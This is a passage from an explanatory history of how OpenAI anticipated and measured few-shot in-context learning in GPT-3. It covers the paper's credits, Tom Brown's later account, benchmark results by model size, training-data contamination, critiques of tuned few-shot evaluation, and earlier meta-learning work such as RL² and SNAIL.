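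The list of contributions at the end of the GPT-3 paper is more useful evidence, because it credits particular people with particular discoveries. According to the list, Alec Radford "originally demonstrated few-shot learning occurs in language models". This must refer to work before GPT-3, most likely the two tests in the GPT-2 paper that used example translations and answered questions. OpenAI's researchers thus dated the discovery of few-shot learning to an earlier model, even though the GPT-2 paper had called those tests zero-shot.

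Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish receive two credits. The first is that they "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and used scaling laws to guide decisions about model and dataset size. The second is that they "showed" that larger models learn more quickly in context, and systematically studied learning curves, prompts and evaluation methods. The change from "predicted" to "showed" could be accidental, but it fits the published record, which contains an explicit forecast of lower loss but not of few-shot learning.

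The paper's list of contributions describes Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up this type of model and credits Dario Amodei with designing and leading the research. Pranav Shyam "assisted with connections to few-shot learning and meta-learning literature". Meta-learning research may have shaped the project, or the authors may only have looked for parallels when they wrote the paper. In the acknowledgements, they thank Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano for early discussions of scaling, and Harrison Edwards and Yura Burda for discussing and experimenting with in-context learning. Several people at OpenAI evidently experimented with it, but the paper does not describe what Edwards and Burda tried or when.

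OpenAI gave the press a different account. In an undated statement about the paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had set out to make a model ten times larger than any before it, and that "out of this model emerged a new capability". They identified this capability as few-shot learning.

This statement is difficult to reconcile with the paper. Radford had already demonstrated the capability, and the co-authors had hypothesised that it would grow with scale, so it was neither new nor entirely unexpected. The paper deserves more weight on this point because its credits are specific and thirty-one co-authors had an interest in getting them right. The statement was a short summary for journalists, and "new" may have meant only that the ability had become good enough to use. Still, readers who believe that few-shot learning surprised OpenAI can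 cite the statement as support.

### Decisions made before the results

Before training GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove test material from the training data. Brown and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words that the training text shared with their test sets, and deleted the matches along with 200 characters on either side. For GPT-2, OpenAI had looked for such overlaps only after training. A bug in the new filter caused it to miss many overlaps, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so the team estimated the effect on each test separately.

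This failed attempt at filtering shows that OpenAI had already chosen many of the tests by the time it trained GPT-3. It added at least one later, a test of physical common sense called PIQA, which came out after it had assembled the training data. But the filtering doesn't show how OpenAI planned to run the tests, because fine-tuning would also have required clean test sets.

They also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens as GPT-3. The stated purpose was to test whether loss and performance on language tasks improved smoothly with size. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so all seven together needed only about a seventh as much as GPT-3. The series shows that the team cared about the trend as well as the largest model's score, since a company that simply wanted the best possible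 system would have had less use for the smaller models.

OpenAI's most revealing choice was to keep a model that reads only from left to right. By 2019 many of the systems that performed best after fine-tuning were bidirectional, like Google's BERT. Reading in both directions helps a model compare two sentences and go back over a long passage to find a short answer. Based on earlier research, Brown and colleagues expected a large bidirectional model to beat GPT-3 at fine-tuning. They suggest that reading in one direction may also explain some of GPT-3's weak few-shot results, for instance in judging whether one sentence implies another.

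OpenAI's researchers say they chose a left-to-right model because they were interested in in-context learning. Such a model can continue any prompt, and it is easy to calculate the probability it assigns to each possible answer. They also say the simpler design made it easier to build a model as large as GPT-3.

The practical reason might have been enough on its own, since OpenAI had used the same basic design for GPT-1 and GPT-2 and had working code for it. But the company knew from other groups' results that this design was at a disadvantage in fine-tuning. It makes little sense to spend so much on such a model without hoping to use it some other way. The choice is good evidence that the team cared about prompting before training began, but it doesn't show that they foresaw how well prompting would work.

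The training data, by contrast, show no special effort to encourage in-context learning. The team filtered web pages for their resemblance to text they considered high-quality, such as WebText, Wikipedia and books, and removed near-duplicates. They filled each window of 2,048 tokens by joining short documents with a special marker between them, and the model had to learn that anything before the marker was irrelevant. To teach learning from examples deliberately, they could have grouped similar documents or made up sequences of solved problems.

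Brown and colleagues knew of such alternatives. In their discussion of earlier work, they suggest that future research could use computer programs to generate many explicit tasks. For GPT-3, they relied instead on what they call the "natural" range of tasks in ordinary text.

### Tom Brown's account

In August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, its first author, Tom Brown (2020), said in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown* that GPT-3 was about validating three predictions. Loss would continue to fall as models grew, in-context learning would improve with size, and lower loss would go with better performance on many tasks. He attributed the first two predictions to the scaling paper and the third to the GPT-2 paper.

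Brown described the GPT-2 paper as making a rough prediction without much evidence and "waggling its eyebrows suggestively". Radford, who liked to get the best possible performance out of a system, had told Brown that he struggled to write the paper because GPT-2 was terrible at many of its tasks. Brown thought the results were valuable because the scores rose with model size.

Brown said he had been only loosely involved in the scaling laws research, although he is a co-author, and that he mainly used its results to plan GPT-3. He called the forecasts "incredibly detailed". He recalled that the three predictions together had enough support for OpenAI to invest in two orders of magnitude more computation.

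Before the training run, he guessed that there was "maybe a 60% chance" that the loss would stay on the predicted curve. The physicists on the project were more optimistic and had "more trust in the law of straight lines". The team therefore disagreed about the best-supported of the three predictions. It also had good reasons for doubt, because Kaplan and colleagues had placed the possible breakdown of their formulas so close to GPT-3's size.

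He recalled the 60% figure after the loss had followed the curve. People who know an outcome tend to remember being more confident of it than they were, so his original estimate may have been lower. It is unlikely to have been much higher, because he had no obvious reason to play down his confidence in a successful project. The contrast with the physicists also gives the memory some detail.

The figure also applies only to the loss, and Brown gave no probability for the prediction about in-context learning. When he showed the curves of loss by position, he said that this was "basically what ended up in GPT-3 being the in-context learning". He thought the finding had not really surprised people, but that nobody had studied it very carefully. This is the clearest statement by a team member that the team connected the curves with few-shot learning.

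It is not clear exactly what had not surprised them. Few researchers would have doubted that a model predicts better as it reads further into a document, but claiming that dozens of solved examples would greatly improve its answers goes further. Brown treated the second claim as a continuation of the first. This is natural for a researcher who thinks of both as picking up on a pattern, but by August 2020 he had already seen GPT-3's few-shot results, so his account cannot show whether the connection seemed as close in 2019.

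His predictions did not extend to particular skills. He said that lower loss had improved results on most tasks but not all, and that GPT-3 was no better than random guessing at judging whether one sentence follows from another. He did not know why. The GPT-3 paper does contain one narrower expectation, which came from outside OpenAI and concerned factual knowledge stored in a model's weights. Other researchers had recently found that a large model could answer factual questions from memory surprisingly well after fine-tuning, and suggested that even larger models might do better. Brown and colleagues tested that idea with GPT-3.

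### A general belief in large networks

Sutskever's confidence was older and less specific. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview recorded before the Covid-19 pandemic and therefore before the GPT-3 paper, he recalled realising in about 2010 that researchers could train large, deep networks end to end. He concluded that a very big network trained on plenty of labelled examples "must succeed". His main doubt was whether there would be enough computing power for a convincing result.

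This kind of belief helps explain why OpenAI was willing to bet on larger models, but it was not a forecast of in-context learning. Sutskever was describing supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples of one task, and his belief would have justified a larger model of almost any type. The GPT-3 paper calls him an early advocate of scaling but does not say what he expected the model to learn.

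### Who noticed what, and when

The table lists the evidence in chronological order. Some events have no exact date, and their place depends on what the participants wrote or said later.

| Date | Event | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, with tests that include solved examples in the prompt | Few-shot learning, under the name "zero-shot" |
| October 2019 | Google publishes T5, a large text model; work on GPT-3 is already under way, as Brown recalls | Start of the project |
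| Before GPT-3's training, no exact date | Kaplan and McCandlish predict continued gains from a giant model, according to Brown and colleagues | Scale in general |
| Before GPT-3's training, no exact date | Brown gives the loss trend a 60% chance of continuing, by his later account | Lower loss |
| January 23, 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish the scaling laws and the curves of loss by position | Lower loss, and in-context learning in the broad sense |
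| By May 2020, no exact date | Edwards and Burda experiment with in-context learning, according to Brown and colleagues | In-context learning, details unknown |
| May 2020 | Brown and colleagues publish the GPT-3 paper and call stronger in-context learning with scale "plausible" | Few-shot learning |
| August 2020 | Brown lists the three predictions in a talk | Loss, in-context learning and task performance |
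| After the paper, no exact date | Brown and colleagues describe few-shot learning to the press as a capability that "emerged" | Few-shot learning |

The largest gap in the record is between February 2019 and January 2020, when OpenAI went from planning to fine-tune GPT-2 to preparing a much larger model for use without fine-tuning. None of these documents records when the plan changed or who proposed the change. The project had begun by October 2019, so the reasons for it must predate the published scaling laws. The researchers could have discussed their measurements long before they wrote them up.

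The experiments by Edwards and Burda could matter more than anything else in the table, but the acknowledgement is consistent with two accounts of them. If, before OpenAI trained GPT-3, they gave GPT-2 or a somewhat larger model prompts with varying numbers of examples, then OpenAI had direct evidence about few-shot learning and based its expectation on more than an analogy with falling loss. If they worked with GPT-3 itself, their experiments were part of the discovery.

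## The GPT-3 experiment: model size against number of examples

OpenAI had a precise forecast of GPT-3's loss but only a general expectation about in-context learning. The experiment in the GPT-3 paper tested both. Brown and colleagues varied model size and the number of solved examples in the prompt, whereas the GPT-2 paper had varied only model size.

### Eight models and up to a hundred examples

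The eight models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each trained on 300 billion tokens and had a context window of 2,048 tokens. Most steps roughly double or triple the number of parameters, but the last multiplies it by more than thirteen. The experiment tested no models between the two largest sizes, so when a score rose sharply between them, the results can't show whether it rose gradually or suddenly.

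Filtered web pages made up about 60% of the training text, the enlarged WebText 22%, books 16% and Wikipedia 3%. OpenAI packed these documents together without arranging them into sets of examples, so a prompt with 64 quiz questions and their answers resembled little of the training text other than any web pages that already had this format.

For each test question, a program drew K solved examples at random from the task's training set and placed them before the question, separated by one or two line breaks. Two tests, LAMBADA and StoryCloze, had no training set, so their examples came from the development sets, which researchers normally use for tuning. The largest K ranged from 5 for QuAC, a test with long passages, to 100 for a set of science questions. On multiple-choice tests, the program compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. On most others, the model wrote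 the answer.

The weights are the same at every K, so any difference between a model's scores with and without examples must come from the prompt. For a model with N parameters, the gain from K examples is

gain(N, K) = score(N, K) − score(N, 0)

A larger model may score higher at every K only because it learned more in training, in which case the gain from examples stays level as N grows. If larger models are also better at learning from a prompt, the gain should rise with N. Brown and colleagues averaged scores on 42 tests and found that the few-shot average rose faster with model size than the zero-shot average. They warned that this average is not a rigorous measure, and the gain follows very different patterns on different tests.

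As forecast, loss followed the earlier trend for another two orders of magnitude of computation, with at most a slight deviation at the end.

### Removing symbols from words

Most standard tests use tasks that may have appeared in a model's training data. Brown and colleagues therefore made up some tasks that were unlikely to be there, including five word puzzles built from 10,000 common words. In one, a random space or punctuation mark separates the letters of a word, and the model has to restore the word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession".

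GPT-3 solved 8.3% of these puzzles with no example, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 66.9%, probably from a run with a different random draw of examples.) Brown and colleagues plotted scores like these against K to produce an in-context learning curve for each of several model sizes. The curves were steeper for larger models, meaning that each additional example improved their accuracy more. Accuracy also improved when the prompt included a description of the task.

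Two other puzzles followed the same pattern, with lower scores. On words whose last letters had been moved to the front, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", GPT-3 scored 3.7% with no examples, 21.7% with one and 37.9% with 100. On anagrams that kept only the first and last letters in place, it scored 2.3%, 8.6% and 15.1% with the same numbers of examples. These tasks are harder for a language model than they look because its tokens often cover most of a word, so it has to work out how they are spelled before it can rearrange the letters.

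Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", though they could not rule out that the training text contained something similar. The zero-shot scores are a weak baseline because all five puzzles came with the same instruction, to "unscramble the letters into a word", which poorly describes deleting punctuation. Part of the rise from 8.3% to 45.4% may have come from a single example that cleared up a misleading instruction. The further rise to 67.2% is harder to explain this way, because the first example already makes the rule fairly plain.

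The researchers also gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use each one in a sentence. The prompt said that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes". There were only six words, and a person wrote the sentence for the first one as an example. But GPT-3 could have learned the meanings only from the prompt, and the researchers say they didn't retry or omit any attempts.

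### What examples added on standard tests

The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent with no examples and then with a few-shot prompt, for four of the eight sizes.

| Test | Examples | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 64 | 0.6 → 1.7 | 4.4 → 9.7 | 7.8 → 21.0 | 14.6 → 29.9 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 19.7 → 32.1 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
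| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15 | 42.7 → 22.0 | 63.6 → 57.0 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 76.2 → 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a text) | 20 | 33.7 → 33.5 | 54.7 → 54.9 | 70.9 → 71.3 | 78.9 → 79.3 |

Natural Questions fits the hypothesis best. The gain from examples rose from about 1 point for the smallest model to 15 for the largest, and a single example brought GPT-3 to 23.0%. On TriviaQA, one example brought GPT-3 to 68.0%, but the gain from examples fell from 16 points at 13 billion parameters to 7 at 175 billion because the zero-shot score rose so much. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of Natural Questions may be unusual for GPT-3 and that examples help it adapt. The largest model may have needed less help with the ordinary quiz questions in TriviaQA.

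GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, also beating a fine-tuned system that could look up documents, which scored 68.0%. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored below the 36.6% of the best fine-tuned model that answered without looking up documents.

Larger models can do better on a task without any in-context learning. On HellaSwag, accuracy more than doubled between the smallest and largest models, while examples in the prompt made almost no difference at any size.

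On LAMBADA, Radford and colleagues had been unable to indicate to GPT-2 that its next word had to end the sentence. Brown and colleagues replaced the last word with a blank and showed solved examples in the same format. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by about 10. With only one example, every model did worse than with none, perhaps because they needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

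The format contributed a lot to this result. An appendix lists a LAMBADA score of 77.8% without the blanks, apparently also with examples, which is barely above the zero-shot score of 76.2%. The gain also did not grow steadily with model size. The model with 1.3 billion parameters lost 7 points, the one with 2.7 billion gained 11, and the one with 175 billion gained slightly less than that.

Size accounts for only part of the improvement over GPT-2. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly when given examples in the prompt, while the slightly smaller model in the GPT-3 series answered 9.7%. The GPT-3 models had more training text, including Wikipedia, the source of the answers to these questions. They also had room for more examples in the prompt.

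On the reading comprehension test CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 F1 with no separate examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, compared with GPT-2's 55. As with GPT-2, the zero-shot prompt already included earlier questions and answers about the same document. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports the same of two other reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2, where GPT-3's supposedly zero-shot prompts contained solved questions about the same passage. On such tests, the published gains from adding separate examples probably understate how much solved examples help.

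Examples could also set the genre of a text. When the researchers gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet and wrote replies. With three full news articles in the prompt, it reliably wrote news. Readers could tell its short articles from real ones only 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 76% for articles the smallest model wrote from the same prompt.

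### Translation with one pair and with 64

GPT-3's translation scores were far above GPT-2's. All figures are BLEU scores for the largest model of each generation.

| Direction | GPT-2, with example pairs | GPT-3, no pair | GPT-3, one pair | GPT-3, 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 5 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| French to English | 11.5 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| English to German | not tested | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 |
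| German to English | not tested | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 |
| English to Romanian | not tested | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Romanian to English | not tested | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |

The comparison with GPT-2 is only approximate, because OpenAI no longer filtered out other languages, which made up 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text. BLEU scores also depend on the scoring program. GPT-3's few-shot score from English to French was 32.6 with one program and 39.9 with another, on a run with different examples. But a different program or different examples could not plausibly explain a rise from 5 to 32.6.

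Adding one example translation to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-3's score from Romanian to English. One example cannot have taught the model much Romanian, so it must mainly have helped GPT-3 use what it had already learned. But the wording of the prompt also changed. The zero-shot prompt was a question about the translation, while the prompts with examples put an equals sign between the two sentences. A run with the equals sign and no example would have separated the effect of the example from that of the wording.

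For small models, examples could matter more than size. With 64 example pairs, the model with 350 million parameters scored 20.7 from Romanian to English, slightly above the 19.9 that the full GPT-3 scored without examples. Brown and colleagues describe a smooth improvement with size in all three settings, but this description fits the few-shot scores much better than the zero-shot scores. Without examples, the Romanian-to-English score fell from 16.3 at 2.7 billion parameters to 8.3 at 6.7 billion, then rose to 20.2 at 13 billion.

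### Arithmetic

Performance improved most abruptly on arithmetic. Brown and colleagues wrote ten kinds of problem in words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers as correct. With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 98.9% on two-digit subtraction, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction.

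GPT-3 did much worse on longer problems, answering about 25% correctly with four-digit numbers and 9 to 10% with five-digit numbers. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right and 21.3% of single-digit problems that combined two operations.

The researchers checked whether GPT-3 could have memorised the answers to the arithmetic test. They searched the training text for the test's 2,000 three-digit additions, written in two common ways, and found only 17. For subtraction they found 2. Many of GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failed calculations, such as not carrying a 1.

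Examples helped with arithmetic, but size helped more. The full GPT-3 did significantly better without any examples than all the smaller models did with them. The smaller models evidently could not do the calculations well, even when examples showed what kind of answer the question called for.

### Tasks that GPT-3 could not pick up

None of the models learned to reverse a word. With 100 examples of the form "stcejbo = objects", GPT-3 got 0.4% right, and some of those were palindromes such as "kayak", which need no reversing. GPT-3 could therefore fail to apply a simple rule even when the prompt contained many examples of it.

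GPT-3 was also weak at comparing two pieces of text. In the WiC test, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives about 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, and the researchers tried several other ways of phrasing the task without much success. In ANLI, the model has to decide whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds. The smaller models scored at chance on all three, so even 40.2% was an improvement.

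These weak results lowered GPT-3's score on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. With 32 examples for each task, it averaged 71.8, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. Its results varied widely between tasks. On COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0% and BERT-Large scored 70.6%, but on WiC GPT-3 was 20 points behind BERT-Large.

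Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to outscore BERT-Large on SuperGLUE, whereas BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples. This large saving in labelled data required a model with roughly 500 times as many parameters. The average SuperGLUE score rose with both model size and the number of examples, up to the 32 that would reliably fit in the context window.

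### Smooth improvements and jumps

Few-shot scores on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HellaSwag and Romanian-to-English translation rose at every step in model size, though most of the improvement in translation came between the two smallest models. On each test, the largest model's score was not very surprising given the results up to 13 billion parameters.

Accuracy on arithmetic jumped at the final increase in model size, as did accuracy on some of the comparison tasks. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest model did convincingly better than guessing. On a set of analogy questions from the American SAT college entrance exam, GPT-3 rose from 53.7% with no examples to 65.2% with several, above the 57% average of college applicants. Smaller models did not benefit from the examples in this way. Few-shot accuracy on LAMBADA jumped earlier, from 57.0% at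 1.3 billion parameters to 78.1% at 2.7 billion.

The jumps at the end may be less sudden than they look, because the last step in size was so large. A model with 50 billion parameters might have done three-digit sums moderately well, or it might have failed almost all of them. The scoring might also explain some of the jumps, since an answer with one wrong digit counts as entirely wrong. Either way, OpenAI's researchers saw that GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers after a series of smaller models that mostly could not.

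Before the training run, Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth loss curve could hide changes of this kind. Brown and colleagues hypothesized that in-context learning would improve with scale. They were right on average, but their hypothesis did not identify which tasks would benefit, so they could not have used it to predict that examples would help so much with Natural Questions and hardly at all with HellaSwag.

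### Test material in the training text

The filter meant to remove test questions from the training text had failed on long documents such as books, so Brown and colleagues tried to measure how much this affected the scores. For each test, they removed every item that shared a long enough run of words (usually 8 to 13) with the training text, then compared the score on the remaining "clean" items with the score on all items.

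The researchers flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the tests for possible overlap with the training text, but most scores hardly changed when those items were removed. On LAMBADA, for instance, they flagged 43% of the passages, and accuracy was 86.0% on the rest, compared with 86.4% on the full test. Many of the matches were harmless. Over 90% of the items in three reading tests were flagged, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained only the passage, not the questions and answers.

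*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* marks two results with an asterisk because overlap with the training text may have raised the scores. The researchers found 132 of the 273 items of the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, in the training text, and accuracy was 2.6% lower on the clean items. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they flagged 29% of the items, and accuracy was 3 points lower on the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, although it had much less capacity to memorise, so they suspected that the flagged questions were just easier. They dropped several other tests because the training text contained almost all of them.

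Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss the effect of memorised answers if the clean items happen to be easier than the others. But leaked answers are a bigger problem for GPT-3's overall scores than for the evidence of in-context learning. A model that has memorised an answer can often give it without any examples, which would raise the zero-shot score too and make the gain from examples look smaller. The made-up puzzles are also fairly safe from leaks. The check flagged 86% of the symbol puzzles, but only because it ignored punctuation and so matched the scrambled words with ordinary ones.

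### Labelled examples outside the prompt

A few-shot score can depend on many more labelled examples than the prompt contains. More examples in the prompt were usually but not always better, so when a task had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried several values of K on the development set and used the best one for the test. They also used development data to choose a scoring method for some multiple-choice tests.

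*Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning* (2023) found the same irregularity. GPT-3's accuracy on CB, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, was highest with two examples and fell with four. CB's development set has only 56 questions, so chance may account for some of this.

The method of choosing examples may have limited the performance of GPT-3, and of the smaller models even more. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) criticises filling a prompt with random examples from different classes, because the long context can be hard to use, "especially for a smaller model". If that is right, part of the difference between the learning curves of small and large models reflects how well they use long prompts of mixed examples.

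Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) made the most direct challenge to the few-shot scores in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They argued that a researcher who tunes the prompt on a large labelled set is not doing few-shot learning, since those labels could have been used for ordinary training. They called this "tuned" few-shot learning and put GPT-3's results in this category. In "true" few-shot learning, the researcher has only the few examples and must also use them to choose the prompt.

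Perez and colleagues measured how much this restriction reduces performance. They used 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, each with about 12 wordings and five solved examples. To choose a wording without extra data, they used cross-validation, hiding one example at a time and measuring how well the model predicted its answer from the other four. They also tried a method in which the model predicts each example from those before it. They ran both methods on nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3 and four of GPT-2.

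Both methods did only slightly better than choosing a wording at random. The chosen wordings were on average 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, which earlier researchers would have found with held-out examples. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. In the worst 5% of cases, it chose a wording that did about 40% worse than average. Perez and colleagues found that the risk of a very bad choice increased with model size, and concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated true few-shot ability.

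*RAFT* (2021), a later benchmark for sorting real-world texts into categories, chose its settings under this restriction. It compared prompts for GPT-3 by cross-validation on the training examples, where instructions written for each task got an average F1 score of 0.593 and generic instructions got 0.551.

The criticism is strongest against comparisons with fine-tuned systems, such as the claim that GPT-3 overtook BERT-Large with fewer than eight examples per task. It is much weaker against the evidence that GPT-3 learns from its prompt at all. A loss of 5 to 7 points would erase most or all of the few-shot gain on TriviaQA, but not the 15-point gain on Natural Questions or the 59-point gain on the symbol puzzles. Perez and colleagues also used different tasks from these, and a badly worded prompt would probably lower the zero-shot score too.

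## Earlier experiments: had meta-learning research predicted it?

GPT-3 could get better at a task within a prompt while its weights stayed fixed. Meta-learning researchers had already trained much smaller networks to do this with mathematical functions, handwritten characters, slot machines and mazes. Someone who knew their work in early 2019 had good reason to expect this ability from any network with a memory and suitable training. It is less clear whether such a person had reason to expect it from a model trained on web pages, or to expect it to improve so much with size.

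### Learning with fixed weights

A program that computes a running average never rewrites its own code. It stores a total and a count, updates both whenever a number arrives, and gives better estimates as more numbers come in. A recurrent neural network can learn in the same way. It reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its internal state, from each step to the next:

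(prediction, new state) = f(input, old state)

The weights define f and stay fixed after training. The state depends on everything the network has read so far, so the network can answer the same question differently after different examples. If training has made f a good procedure for updating the state, the network can learn from its input without any change to f.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are Transformers and have no recurrent state. They compute a set of numbers, called activations, for every token in the context. An operation called attention lets the computation for later tokens use the activations of earlier ones, so these activations serve the same purpose as a recurrent state.

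The idea of learning with fixed weights goes back to at least 1990. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) cites work by Cotter and Conwell from that year to support the claim that a network can improve at new tasks while its weights stay constant. Cotter and Conwell worked on supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct answers.

In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell published the version that later researchers built on. They trained a recurrent network on a series of tasks, and in each one it had to learn a different function from the same family, such as the quadratic functions. At every step, the network received a number x and the correct y for the previous x, and had to output the y for the new x. An ordinary training algorithm adjusted the weights across the whole series.

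As training went on, the network needed fewer steps to reach accurate answers on each new function. After an initial training period, it could learn a quadratic function it had never seen from a small number of points, with its weights held constant. The input was very similar to a few-shot prompt, with a series of questions and correct answers followed by a new question. Garg and colleagues' 2022 experiment with random functions has nearly the same design.

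### Labels that changed in every episode

A network can do well on a series of examples without learning anything from them, because its weights may already contain the answers. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, ruled this out by changing the labels between episodes. They used Omniglot, a collection of more than 1,600 types of handwritten character with only a few examples of each. In every episode, a program picked five types at random and assigned them random labels, so a character with label 2 in one episode could have label 5 in the next.

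The network saw the characters one at a time and had to name the label of each. The correct label arrived one step late, together with the next character:

(x₁, nothing), (x₂, y₁), (x₃, y₂), …

Each character kept its label for only one episode, so storing the pairings in the weights would not have helped in later episodes. To do well, the network had to hold each character in memory until its label arrived, store the two together and look up the label when a similar character appeared. It did this with an external memory, a table of numbers that it could write to and search by content.

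After 100,000 training episodes, Santoro and colleagues froze the network's weights and tested it on types of character it had never seen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by how many times a character of the same type had appeared in the episode. Random guessing gives 20%.

| | 1st time | 2nd time | 5th time | 10th time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with no memory | 24.4 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
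| LSTM (recurrent network) | 24.4 | 49.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Network with external memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| Human participants | 34.5 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 92.4 |

The network without a memory never did much better than guessing, which confirms that the weights alone were not enough. The network with external memory beat chance even on characters it was seeing for the first time. It seems to have made educated guesses by avoiding labels it had already linked to other characters, and some human participants said they did the same.

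These results are clearer evidence of learning from context than most of the GPT-3 tests. A translation prompt can work because the model already learned French in training, but the network could not have learned in advance that a particular character would have label 4. However, the network learned only one kind of task, matching new characters to arbitrary labels, and it had been trained on that task 100,000 times.

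Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, trained a network to label a new example by comparing it with a small labelled set in its input, without fine-tuning for new classes. The network reached 95% accuracy on Omniglot, compared with 88% for competing methods. The researchers also devised a similar task using text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection for testing language models. Meta-learning research had therefore brought learning from a few examples into language modelling by 2016, but with a purpose-built task.

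### Agents that learned how to explore

In November 2016, two groups extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives rewards for its actions but nobody tells it the right action. One group was at DeepMind and the other at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Both used "bandit" problems, which are like a row of slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. A good player has to try several machines to find out which pays best, but every pull on a bad machine wastes a turn.

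Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network on many randomly generated problems of this kind. At each step, the network received its last action and the resulting reward as input. It kept its state throughout each problem and lost it when a new one began. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over each problem. This training favored early exploration, since the information gained would help the network get more reward in later turns.

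With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the trained network earned an average of 83.5 on new problems. The Gittins index, a method mathematicians had designed for bandit problems, earned 82.8, and random play earned 49.9. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 compared with 463.7.

Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes from images alone. It had two attempts at each maze, and the layout stayed the same for both. In new mazes, its successful routes took an average of 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, so it was using what it had seen. When they gave it five attempts, it did not improve after the second. It sometimes forgot where the target was and started exploring again.

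At DeepMind, Wang and colleagues trained a network with only 48 recurrent units on 20,000 two-machine problems of 100 pulls each. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new problems. It did better than two standard bandit algorithms, but not as well as the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best 5 of 100 training settings, so a typical run would have done worse. When they removed the reward from its input, the network did no better than chance.

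They also tested problems in which one machine's chance of paying out was always one minus the other's, so a loss on the left machine suggested that the right one was more likely to pay out. Standard algorithms ignore this connection unless someone builds it in. The network was meant to learn it from the training problems, so that its learned procedure would suit those tasks. Similarly, a language model that learns to learn from text should be better at the kinds of task that text contains.

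Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the OpenAI paper, and later the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. So at least one of the people behind GPT-2 knew from his own work that a network could acquire a learning procedure in its activations, and OpenAI didn't need to get the idea from another lab. This doesn't show that he expected a language model to do the same.

### Attention over earlier examples

Recurrent networks must store everything they have read in a state of fixed size. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), Mishra and colleagues considered this a serious obstacle to meta-learning because such a network has limited memory and cannot pick out a particular past experience. In *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017), they introduced SNAIL, a network that combines attention with temporal convolution, which gathers information from a limited stretch of earlier steps. The attention layers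 can use information from any earlier step, but not from later ones.

SNAIL's input is a row of examples with their labels, followed by one example without a label:

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁), (xₜ, ?)

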